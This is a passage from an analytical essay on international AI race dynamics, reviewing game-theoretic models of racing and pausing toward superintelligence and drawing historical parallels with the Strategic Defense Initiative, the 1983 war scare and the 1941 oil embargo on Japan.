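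Extra teams usually add to the danger, which supports the Leviathan argument that one project would be safer than many. The paper itself suggests that groups merge, a friendlier way to reduce their number than beating them. There may be many to merge. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries.

The runner-up in this model chooses only once, between racing and holding back, and cannot steal the leader's work. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models a race over time between two states. Each can deploy a risky technology now or wait to understand it better. Knowledge arrives partly by chance, so the laggard can catch up. Either state can choose a more powerful version of the technology, which is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both.

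If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead. In that case, both would be safer if the laggard caught up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. A runner far behind accepts defeat, and runners who are neck and neck may not risk being caught cheating, but a runner slightly behind knows that he can win only by cutting corners.

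The distant laggard gives up in this model because even a reckless deployment would give it little chance of winning. This is the clearest support the race models offer for a commanding lead. But a country that starts level with its rival can only reach such a lead by passing through a stage at which the rival is close enough to win by deploying recklessly. The model therefore suggests that a very large lead could calm the race once a country has it, but that trying to get one is dangerous.

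### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which even a state that is far behind may keep racing. Two states choose once between racing for superintelligence and pausing. "Pausing" here means developing slowly and with complete safety, so a pausing state can still win. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A safe win is worth 1, and the harm from losing control, C, may be much larger.

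Four kinds of world can result:

- In Safe Harmony, both states pause.
- In Preemption, both race.
- In Trust, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and otherwise race.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races.

According to the formulas in the paper's appendix, a lead can make the frontrunner more careful and the laggard less careful. Suppose the winner takes everything and capability is a fairly reliable guide to who wins (the paper's σ is 0.1). If the states are level, both race when C is below about 1.6, both pause when C is above about 8.9, and between those values they are in the world of Trust. If one state has a lead of 0.3, it pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival races unless C is above about 3.9.

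The laggard behaves this way because racing costs it nothing if it loses. Racing against a frontrunner that has paused raises its chance of winning from about 5% to 18%, and it risks causing a catastrophe only if it wins. When C is 1, this gamble is worth about 8% of the value of a safe win to the laggard, so it would give up if racing cost more than that. With a lead of 0.5, a cost of about 1.4% would be enough. A modest cost of taking part would therefore restore the outcome in which the laggard sees the race as hopeless and neither side races. However, much spending on AI pays for itself commercially, which makes it cheap for a state to stay in a race that it expects to lose.

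How much the loser keeps also matters. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, the C at which two evenly matched states are no longer certain to race falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8. An AI monopoly would have the opposite effect, because its purpose is to deny rivals the most powerful AI.

Roussel and colleagues believe a mutual pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes and a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatens humanity. They offer much less evidence about what Chinese leaders fear. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

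### Two equal rivals

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask why two equally capable countries would accelerate when both would prefer a slower pace. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives a smaller payoff, B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, c. A country that stays careful while its rival accelerates still gets AGI first with probability x, which is below one half.

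If a country accelerates while its rival stays careful, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A is the value of winning and B is the value of losing. If A exceeds B by 8 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2. Whether the country accelerates depends on how this compares with c, the loss it risks by accelerating against a careful rival. When c is 1, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, because each accelerates whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. When c is 3, they have a coordination problem, because each would rather stay careful if it trusted the other to do so. A bid for monopoly increases the difference between winning and losing, so it can turn a coordination problem into a prisoner's dilemma.

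Mutual acceleration remains a stable outcome in this model however high c is, because the full shared cost arises as soon as one country accelerates. A country therefore gains no safety by staying careful alone. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, the winner's own precautions determine whether there is a catastrophe, and a state that is frightened enough will pause on its own. The two models thus differ on whether one careful leader can make the world safer, as Aschenbrenner's plan requires.

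In a longer version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI can arrive in any round, and both countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. Restraint is easier when AGI seems distant. In the example where c is 1, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than acceleration for restraint to last. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 1 more per round.

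The two countries in this model are identical, so it cannot show how a rival reacts to a commanding lead. It mostly explains how a race between equals keeps going.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds sabotage to the choices open to the United States and China. The two countries' economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. Root assumes this by starting from a prisoner's dilemma. He then adds repeated play, pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes growing dangers to both sides, such as misuse or loss of control. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can sustain restraint under some conditions.

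### What people do when they fall behind

All these models assume the players calculate correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

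Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, and the clearest was imitation. In their fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

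The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe. But this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead taking more risks. The experiment gives more support to the spiral model's claim that recklessness spreads between players than to a general rule that laggards take more risks. It also didn't test a commanding lead, and each player's risk-taking endangered only that player.

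### A company that plans to stop everyone else

Similar reasoning applies between laboratories in a single country. Some people concerned about AI safety have proposed that the first laboratory with a sufficiently powerful system should carry out a "pivotal act", a drastic step that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous one. One example would be disabling the world's other advanced AI chips. In his 2022 essay *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that a laboratory that plans to force its will on the others gives them reason to distrust it and to race, and that the plan could also damage trust among its own staff.

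The plan raises what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity long before the laboratory has a large enough lead to carry it out. But Critch's argument holds only if other people learn of the plan or at least suspect it. A laboratory that hid its intentions might avoid the hostility, but it would have to recruit people for a project whose purpose it could not discuss. If a foreign government found out, it might well blame the laboratory's home state.

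### Is China in the race?

In all of these models, both sides strongly want to win, but China may not. Rendall and colleagues point out that secrecy and technology controls in AI have not yet reached the scale of those in the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

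Some of those actors presumably believe it. But Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in faster development and lighter regulation. In August 2026, for instance, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated a foreign threat. That is a reason to be cautious about the companies' claims, though it doesn't show that they are false.

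There is evidence on the other side. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think-tank in Washington, used this to argue that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The plan shows that at least one major Chinese company takes superintelligence seriously enough to announce it as a goal, but it is weaker evidence about the Chinese state. Alibaba also sells computing services, so the investment could make commercial sense even if superintelligence never arrives. Abraham and colleagues mention signs that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models first.

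It is even harder to tell whether American talk of a race has changed what China does. Alibaba's plan followed the proposal in Washington for a Manhattan Project for AGI, but it also followed rapid commercial progress that would have attracted investment anyway. Showing that the talk had an effect would require evidence that Chinese decision-makers changed a budget or a project because of it. Even Rendall and colleagues warn only that such talk could change China's behavior.

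Public statements don't settle the question either. Beijing's complaint about Amodei's September 2026 call for a large democratic lead could equally have come from a frightened government or an ambitious one that wanted its rival to slow down. The complaint does show that Beijing noticed the call and presented it as hostile, even though the speaker was the head of a company. This fits the spiral model's account of how such statements sound abroad, but it isn't evidence of what China has spent or built in response.

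### How long would a lead last?

A lead can discourage a rival only if the rival expects it to last. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think that espionage would soon wipe out any advantage in AI. The American atomic monopoly was brief, and a trained AI model is easier to steal than a bomb factory. If the leader's work keeps leaking, the rival may never conclude that the race is hopeless. It would stay close behind, which Stafford and colleagues consider the most dangerous situation when the laggard is very hostile.

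However, a rival that can easily copy the leader has less reason to gamble. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their results would change if coming second were advantageous because the follower could benefit from the leader's work. Karl Mueller similarly suggests that China might be content to copy American AGI if it believed that the leader could do nothing decisive before the copy was ready, though an intelligence explosion would undermine that belief.

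## How did the Soviet Union react to the Strategic Defense Initiative and the tensions of 1983?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), an American missile-defence programme nicknamed Star Wars, is the closest precedent for a technology that might cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. President Ronald Reagan announced the idea in a televised speech on 23 March 1983. A working shield could have left the Soviet Union unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The programme never produced such a shield, but Soviet leaders had to decide how to respond before they knew that.

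In his *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (1983), Reagan granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but he now wanted a system that would destroy missiles in flight. He asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" (quoted in Time's *Reagan for the Defense*). Both superpowers had agreed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 to keep such defences very limited. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004), about 80% of the speech had nothing to do with missile defence and argued for rearming against the Soviet threat, so Moscow heard the proposal for a purely defensive shield alongside a long call for more weapons.

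### Why a shield can look like a weapon

Suppose the Soviet Union has 2,000 warheads and the United States has 300 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If the Soviet Union launches them all, the interceptors destroy about 240 warheads and the other 1,760 get through.

Now suppose the United States attacks first and destroys 95% of the Soviet warheads before launch. Only 100 remain, so the United States can fire three interceptors at each. The chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so on average fewer than one warhead gets through.

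| Soviet attack | Warheads launched | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All forces, launched first | 2,000 | 1,760 |
| Retaliation after an American first strike | 100 | about 1 |
| The same retaliation, with nine decoys per warhead | 100 | 76 |

A shield that is nearly useless against a full attack can therefore be very effective against retaliation, so it is most valuable to a country that strikes first. But the defence might easily fail. In the last row of the table, the interceptors cannot tell warheads from decoys, so they face 1,000 objects and destroy only about 24 real warheads.

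The numbers are invented, and assuming that interceptors fail independently makes the shield look more effective than it would be. Even without decoys, there is about a 55% chance that at least one warhead gets through. An American president who struck first would still risk losing a city, which is Fearon's objection to disarming strikes in general. But a Soviet planner could not be sure that every future president would refuse to take that risk.

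American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) quotes an American intelligence estimate from the period, according to which Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their defences against a full-scale attack but would value them against a weakened retaliation.

Yuri Andropov, who had become the Soviet leader four months earlier after running the KGB, made this argument within days of Reagan's speech. Arthur Hartman, the American ambassador in Moscow, summarised Andropov's interview with the newspaper Pravda in a *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1983). Andropov charged that the United States wanted missile defence so it could strike first and leave the Soviet Union unable to strike back. He said the ABM Treaty had linked offensive and defensive weapons, and warned that his country would not let the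 United States gain military superiority.

Hartman thought the tone was the sharpest from a top Soviet leader in some time, but he attributed it only partly to missile defence. Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" earlier that month, and the two governments were disputing whether Moscow had kept its promise to stop deploying medium-range missiles.

### What the Soviet government decided

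Andropov's interview was both a policy statement and propaganda, so it is weak evidence of what he believed. Podvig used better evidence from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. These papers include official documents and Kataev's notes from the time.

At first the Soviet government did very little. The commission that oversaw military industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and Podvig found none that he could link to Reagan's proposal. In August the Soviet Union proposed a treaty against space weapons and stopped testing its anti-satellite weapons, but both steps continued earlier policies. The United States did not formally establish SDI until 1984, and until then Soviet officials did not appreciate how large it would be.

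Soviet scientists also had reason to doubt the technology. They had worked on powerful lasers for missile defence in the 1970s, but the government ended the programme in 1978 after it failed to produce lasers that could destroy warheads. After Reagan's speech, a commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov studied lasers and other beam weapons and concluded that nobody was likely to deploy even prototypes before about 2000.

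The Soviet defence industry was more enthusiastic, because the American programme gave it an argument for funding its own projects. In July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes that imitated SDI. One, D-20, covered ground-based missile defences. The other, SK-1000, covered space-based defences and anti-satellite weapons. The government wanted the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a full defence, but it did not commit itself to building one.

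Podvig found that few of the projects were new, although the Soviet response looks like the arms race that the spiral model predicts. SK-1000 included almost every Soviet space project, even the Mir space station, probably because the link to SDI made funding easier to get. Some of the weapons also had other causes. The government approved an anti-satellite missile for the MiG-31 fighter in November 1984, two weeks after the United States tested a similar weapon. Soviet industry justified the missile as a response to that American weapon, not to SDI.

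The fate of a space-based laser called Skif shows how priorities then changed. Engineers had started work on it in 1976 but still had no suitable laser by 1984. The 1985 decisions required them to put a mock-up into orbit quickly. But by early 1987 Soviet leaders were trying to restrict American tests in space, and a Soviet weapons test would have undermined them, so officials cancelled the experiments that resembled one. In May the new Energiya rocket launched the spacecraft, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Moscow from a major diplomatic setback. By September all work on the spacecraft had stopped.

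### Cheap ways to defeat an expensive shield

The Soviet Union looked for ways to counter the Strategic Defense Initiative rather than match it. In October 1986, the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, asked for faster work on countermeasures. In 1987 the Soviet Union had two programmes, one to help missiles get through a defence and the other to attack the satellites the defence would depend on.

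The first programme drew on ideas that experts in both countries had discussed openly. Faster-burning engines would give the defence less time to hit a missile during launch. Rotating the missile would spread a laser's heat over its surface. Decoys and manoeuvring warheads would make interception harder later in the flight. One design gave the large SS-18 missile eight separate second stages, so that one target would become several soon after launch. The designers estimated that this would reduce its payload only slightly.

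By Soviet estimates, the second programme cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The comparison with SK-1000 exaggerates the savings because SK-1000 included many unrelated space projects. But the anti-satellite programme relied mostly on proven technology, while a shield would have needed several breakthroughs.

Supporters of SDI had argued, including in a 1984 Pentagon study, that a defence would make ballistic missiles a poor investment and persuade the Soviet Union to stop building them. In a commentary, Podvig (2013) wrote that SDI had "exactly the opposite effect", because Soviet designers began new missile projects to defeat it.

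Podvig's documents support the claim that SDI failed to discourage Soviet missile building, but give weaker support to the claim that it caused a large build-up. Some of the countermeasures began before 1985. The Soviet Union never installed the package of missile improvements and new silos that it approved in 1987 as a contingency plan in case arms talks failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. Three of the other projects reached flight tests by 1990: two anti-satellite systems and a warhead that glides through the atmosphere to avoid missile defences. Russia tested the glider again in 2004 and presented it as an answer to a later American defence programme, so it may be one of the more lasting effects of SDI, even though the United States never built the SDI shield.

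Podvig found no evidence that SDI or the Soviet response to it added much to the burden of Soviet military spending. This weakens another popular claim, that SDI helped end the Cold War by forcing the Soviet Union into a contest it could not afford. The most expensive Soviet projects were older than SDI, and most of the others never got beyond paper research. He warns that Soviet cost figures are very unreliable, so he judged the effort mainly by what the Soviet Union built and tested. That method could miss some research spending, but it is unlikely to miss a programme large enough to bankrupt the country.

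### Reykjavik and the offer to share

SDI had a larger effect on arms control. The Soviet Union had walked out of the nuclear talks in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and agreed a year later to resume them. Some Americans credited SDI with bringing it back, because Moscow insisted on discussing space weapons. Podvig disagrees, because Soviet negotiators returned with much the same positions they had held in 1983 and treated SDI as an obstacle to remove before discussing missile cuts.

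At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, offered far-reaching concessions on offensive weapons. In return he wanted limits on SDI, including a ban on testing it outside the laboratory. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the concessions. This is the clearest case of SDI causing harm, since a dispute over a defence that did not exist prevented the two leaders from agreeing to deep cuts in their arsenals when they had come close to doing so.

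To ease Soviet fears, Reagan offered to share the shield once the United States had developed it, so that both countries would be safe and neither could use it as cover for an attack. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery with the Soviet Union.

His reply was sarcastic but sensible. Reagan was promising to give away a system that would not be ready until long after he had left office, and a later president could have refused. Promises to share the benefits of AI would face the same commitment problem. Knowing in detail how a shield works also makes it easier to defeat, so an American government that still feared a Soviet attack would have had good reason to keep the design secret, even if Reagan had been sincere.

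Gorbachev later stopped insisting on limits to SDI, and in 1987 he and Reagan signed the treaty that eliminated both countries' intermediate-range missiles. Podvig attributes much of the change to the countermeasure plans, and much less of it to American assurances. The plans gave Soviet leaders confidence that they could defeat a shield and preserve their own deterrent if the United States ever built one.

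SDI may have had some benefits. Gerold Yonas, the programme's first chief scientist, always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Fear of SDI may also have made Gorbachev keener to negotiate. But Podvig found no sign that the Soviet Union ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, and it was prepared to postpone reductions and wait for the United States to change its position.

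### The war scare of 1983

The Soviet Union already feared an American attack before Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative. In 1981 the KGB, then led by Andropov, began an intelligence operation called RYaN, from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". It instructed its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise strike.

RYaN also included a computer model that compared Soviet with American power. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) describes its database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors. By 1984 the model put Soviet power at 45% of American power. According to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1990), the KGB wanted the model to show when the Soviet Union had become so weak that striking first might be justified. This would have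 been close to the calculation a declining state makes in Powell's theory. East Germany's foreign intelligence chief doubted that the Soviet Union could make such a computer system work.

In private, Andropov was less alarmed in 1981 than RYaN suggests. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) quotes a conversation that July with Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police. Andropov said the United States was preparing for war but did not want to start one. He thought it sought superiority so that it could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war". This is the kind of peace that a weakening state fears in Fearon's account, but Andropov did not propose attacking.

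The danger seemed greater by 1983 because the United States was about to station new missiles in Western Europe, including the Pershing II, which could reach Soviet targets with very little warning. The commander of Soviet missile defences called the new missiles a "cocked pistol" pointed at Moscow. In June, Andropov told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that war might come through miscalculation.

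On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger aircraft that had entered prohibited Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told Mielke that Soviet authorities had been convinced it was a spy plane and would not have fired if they had known the truth.

On 26 September, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected an error and ignored the warning. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* credits him with averting a panicked retaliation, although nobody can know what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

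In November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In the scenario, Soviet forces had invaded Western Europe and NATO responded with nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and, unlike earlier ones, had commanders simulate the whole progression from normal readiness to general alert. Jones and colleagues add that some aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. The United States had also flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence as part of that autumn's larger series of exercises.

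Soviet forces reacted more strongly than they had to earlier exercises. They flew more than 36 intelligence missions and stopped almost all other military flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Air units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, a senior American air force intelligence officer in Europe, saw some of these signs and advised against raising the readiness of American forces. The exercise ended on 11 November and the crisis passed.

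### Did Soviet leaders expect an attack?

American intelligence agencies at first wrote, in two 1984 estimates, that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict, and they dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. Perroots was unhappy with this view, and in January 1989, shortly before he retired, he wrote a memorandum warning that the exercise could have ended in disaster. His complaint led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body that advised the White House, to reopen the question.

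The Board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. In its report, declassified in 2015, it concluded that important Soviet leaders had genuinely believed that the United States was seeking superiority and might launch a sudden attack. It wrote that the United States might have unknowingly placed relations on a "hair trigger". It also thought that some Soviet forces had prepared to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike during Able Archer.

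The Board also thought analysts should have estimated the likelihood of each explanation for Soviet behaviour and then asked how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. For example, even if there had been only a 20% chance that the fear was real, dismissing it might have been the worse mistake, because ignoring real fear could have led to nuclear war, while taking propaganda seriously would have done much less harm. This is a good reason for caution in a crisis, but it does not make the fear more likely to have been real.

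Simon Miles argues that the story that Able Archer nearly led to war rests mostly on the account of Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for the British. Gordievsky reported that Moscow had sent urgent telegrams during the exercise, and later writers relied on four published versions of his recollections. The documents he smuggled out confirm that RYaN existed, but none of them connects it to Able Archer. According to a 2018 biography that Miles cites, Gordievsky later said that the exercise had shown growing paranoia but was "not a cause of urgent concern".

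Miles also notes that memoirs by senior Soviet officials discuss the crises of the period but leave out Able Archer. Kryuchkov considered the downing of the Korean airliner the most dangerous episode of the 1980s. Using files from the Soviet Union's allies, Miles found that RYaN was far from operational in November 1983 and that Warsaw Pact observers watched Able Archer calmly. Historians who have used Eastern European archives tend to be more sceptical of the war scare than those who have relied on Western ones.

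The allies' files are incomplete because Moscow did not tell its allies everything, and the KGB's own archives are still mostly closed. The Board also had evidence that did not come from Gordievsky. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that campaigns for declassification, Perroots reported intercepted communications about an alert in the Soviet 4th Air Army. He wrote that the alert included preparations for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. Two senior CIA officials who answered his memorandum also called the alert worrying. The State Department has since removed these records from its official history of the period and gave no public explanation at the time.

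In February 1984, a confidential article in the Soviet General Staff's journal said NATO's exercises had become hard to distinguish from preparations for a real attack. The article is better evidence of Soviet fears than a public speech, although officers who wanted larger budgets had reason to exaggerate. In a later report, the CIA admitted it did not know how far Soviet officials had really feared war and how far they had used the scare for their own purposes.

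The Board and Miles may both be partly right, because commanders can put aircraft on alert as a precaution without believing that war is coming. Soviet commanders had reason to be cautious, since the Soviet Union had itself used military exercises as cover for the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. There is fairly strong evidence that some Soviet units took unusual nuclear precautions, but only thin evidence that the Politburo expected an attack that week or considered striking first. Miles is more convincing about the leaders, while the Board was right to worry about the alerts. If Perroots had recommended an American alert, Soviet commanders might have taken it as confirmation of their fears, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

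American leaders had trouble believing that anyone could fear them. A week after the exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that someone ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. The Board later blamed intelligence analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders must know the United States would not start a war, the misreading central to the spiral model.

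### How much did SDI cause?

SDI probably contributed little to the war scare. RYaN began two years before Reagan's speech. A speech to Warsaw Pact leaders published by the National Security Archive, evidently given by Andropov in January 1983, already accused Washington of trying to upset the military balance with missiles designed for a future war. In a letter about the crisis late that year, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee blamed the missiles in Europe. Those missiles had started to arrive, while most of SDI was still only planned.

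SDI may still have made the American missiles seem more threatening. A Soviet planner could imagine the Pershing II destroying command centres and other missiles hitting silos, while the shield intercepted any Soviet missiles that survived. Podvig says that Moscow saw these American programmes as parts of a single effort to change the strategic balance. That makes it hard to separate SDI's effect from that of the other programmes. But the 1983 scare could easily have happened without SDI, unlike the failure at Reykjavik or the countermeasures that followed two days later.

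The Soviet Union did not attack to stop SDI, and Powell's theory helps explain why. War would have destroyed most of what the two countries were competing over. Velikhov's commission expected the key weapons to be many years away, so Soviet leaders had no reason to think they had to act at once. By the time SDI had become a large programme, the Soviet Union also had affordable ways to defeat it. Its restraint is therefore weak evidence that a rival would hold back if it expected an intelligence explosion within months and knew of no way to counter it.

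The United States had spent more than $60 billion on SDI by the end of the century without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. The prospect of one still led the Soviet Union to work on countermeasures and blocked an agreement between two leaders who both wanted fewer nuclear weapons. Soviet physicists could check American claims against what they knew about lasers and their own failed experiments, but a government trying to judge how close a foreign laboratory is to superintelligence would have much less evidence.

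## Does denying a rival technology restrain it or provoke it?

A state that wants to keep its lead can refuse to sell its rivals what they need to catch up, as the United States has done with advanced AI chips since October 2022. Unlike the Strategic Defense Initiative, which threatened the usefulness of weapons the Soviet Union already had, such a ban deprives a rival's industry of supplies. It is much milder than threatening to bomb a data centre, and a rival with fewer chips should find it harder to compete. But critics of such bans often recall that Japan attacked the United States in 1941, a little over four months after losing access to American oil.

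### How a ban can make waiting look worse than fighting

A ban weakens its target slowly. At first, the target still has its armed forces, its stocks and everything it has already built, so it is nearly as dangerous as before. But its leaders know they will be weaker next year and may prefer to act while they can. Fearon and Powell's declining state is in the same position, except that here a rival deliberately causes the decline. An offer to resume sales may not help, because the seller could stop again once the target had made its concessions (the commitment problem).

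A ban is most likely to lead to war under five conditions:

1. The target depends heavily on the banned good.
2. It is living off stocks that run down.
3. It cannot make or buy a substitute in time.
4. It could improve its position by seizing or destroying something within its reach.
5. It cannot accept the terms on which the other side would lift the ban.

A target with a good substitute for the denied technology can wait, and a target has little to gain by fighting if there is nothing useful for it to capture or destroy. Even if all five conditions hold, the target still has to weigh living under the ban against the damage it would suffer in a war.

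Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade keeps the peace, because war would interrupt it, or makes states insecure and aggressive, because they come to depend on foreign goods. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), the political scientist Dale Copeland answers with his trade-expectations theory. According to the theory, a dependent state tends to be peaceful if it expects trade to continue and becomes more warlike if it expects its suppliers to cut it off.

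Suppose a state would gain 3 from continued trade, lose 5 if it were cut off, and lose 1 by going to war. If it thinks trade has a 90% chance of continuing, peace is worth 0.9 × 3 minus 0.1 × 5, or 2.2. At 30%, peace is worth −2.6, so the state does better by fighting, as it does whenever it puts the chance below 50%. A less dependent state that would lose only 1 by being cut off would never do better by fighting, however pessimistic it became. This example uses invented numbers, but it illustrates why a state that depends on a supplier it no longer trusts is more dangerous than one that never depended on that supplier.

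### Japan's oil

Japan had been fighting a full-scale war in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. The American government opposed the war and disliked supplying it, but feared that cutting off supplies could start another. In July 1939 it gave notice that it would end its trade treaty with Japan, which left it free to restrict exports from January 1940. In July 1940 it limited sales of aviation fuel and high-grade scrap metal. When Japanese troops entered the north of French Indochina that September, it banned exports of all scrap iron and steel. Within days Japan had signed an alliance with Germany and Italy.

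Most oil shipments to Japan continued. On 24 July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt explained to a group of civilian volunteers that if the United States had cut off the oil, Japan would probably have invaded the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia) a year earlier, and there would have been a war.

By then Japan was already moving south. On 2 July its leaders had decided to advance even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Later that month Japanese troops entered southern Indochina, from which their aircraft could reach British Malaya and threaten the East Indies. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, and Britain and the Dutch government in exile took similar steps.

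Roosevelt did not announce a complete oil embargo, and Japan could officially still apply for licences to buy oil and for permission to pay with its frozen dollars. But in *Going to War with Japan* (1985), the historian Jonathan Utley describes how a committee of officials, with Dean Acheson of the State Department as its leading figure, never released the money. In his account, Roosevelt learned only in early September that no oil was moving, and by then backing down would have looked weak. Historians still disagree about how much Roosevelt knew and wanted. Either way, a measure he could have tightened or loosened gradually became a total ban within weeks.

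Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor on 31 July that Japan had enough oil for two years, or for eighteen months if it went to war. Each month of waiting therefore used up oil that could have fuelled about three weeks of fighting. Japan's plan to make synthetic oil from coal had fallen far short of its target. The Dutch East Indies produced more oil than Japan used, and the colony had little protection because Germany had occupied the Netherlands in 1940.

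### From September to December 1941

Oil comes up repeatedly in the records of Japanese leaders' meetings, which Nobutaka Ike translated in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). On 6 September they agreed to finish preparing for war by late October, and to decide on war if diplomacy had no prospect of success by early October. Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoe hoped to meet Roosevelt, but American officials wanted the two governments to agree on the main points first. The greatest obstacle was China. General Hideki Tojo, the army minister, refused to withdraw Japan's troops from there, and Konoe resigned on 16 October.

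Tojo replaced Konoe as prime minister. The Emperor asked the new government to reconsider the question without treating the September decision as binding, so its members spent late October and early November comparing three choices: avoid war and endure the shortages, go to war at once, or keep negotiating while preparing to fight. The finance and foreign ministers doubted that the United States would attack if Japan simply waited. Nagano replied that nobody could be sure, and that the enemy's defences would be stronger in three years.

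On 5 November the head of the planning board, Teiichi Suzuki, forecast that even if the invasion succeeded, Japan would get only 0.3 million kilolitres of oil from the East Indies in the first year, 2 million in the second and 4.5 million in the third. He expected a surplus of 2.55 million kilolitres after one year of war, but only 0.15 million after two. If Japan waited a year before fighting, it would use roughly 4 million kilolitres in the meantime. On these figures, a war begun in late 1942 would have exhausted the supply within about twelve months. Tojo said he feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation" within two or three years if it did nothing.

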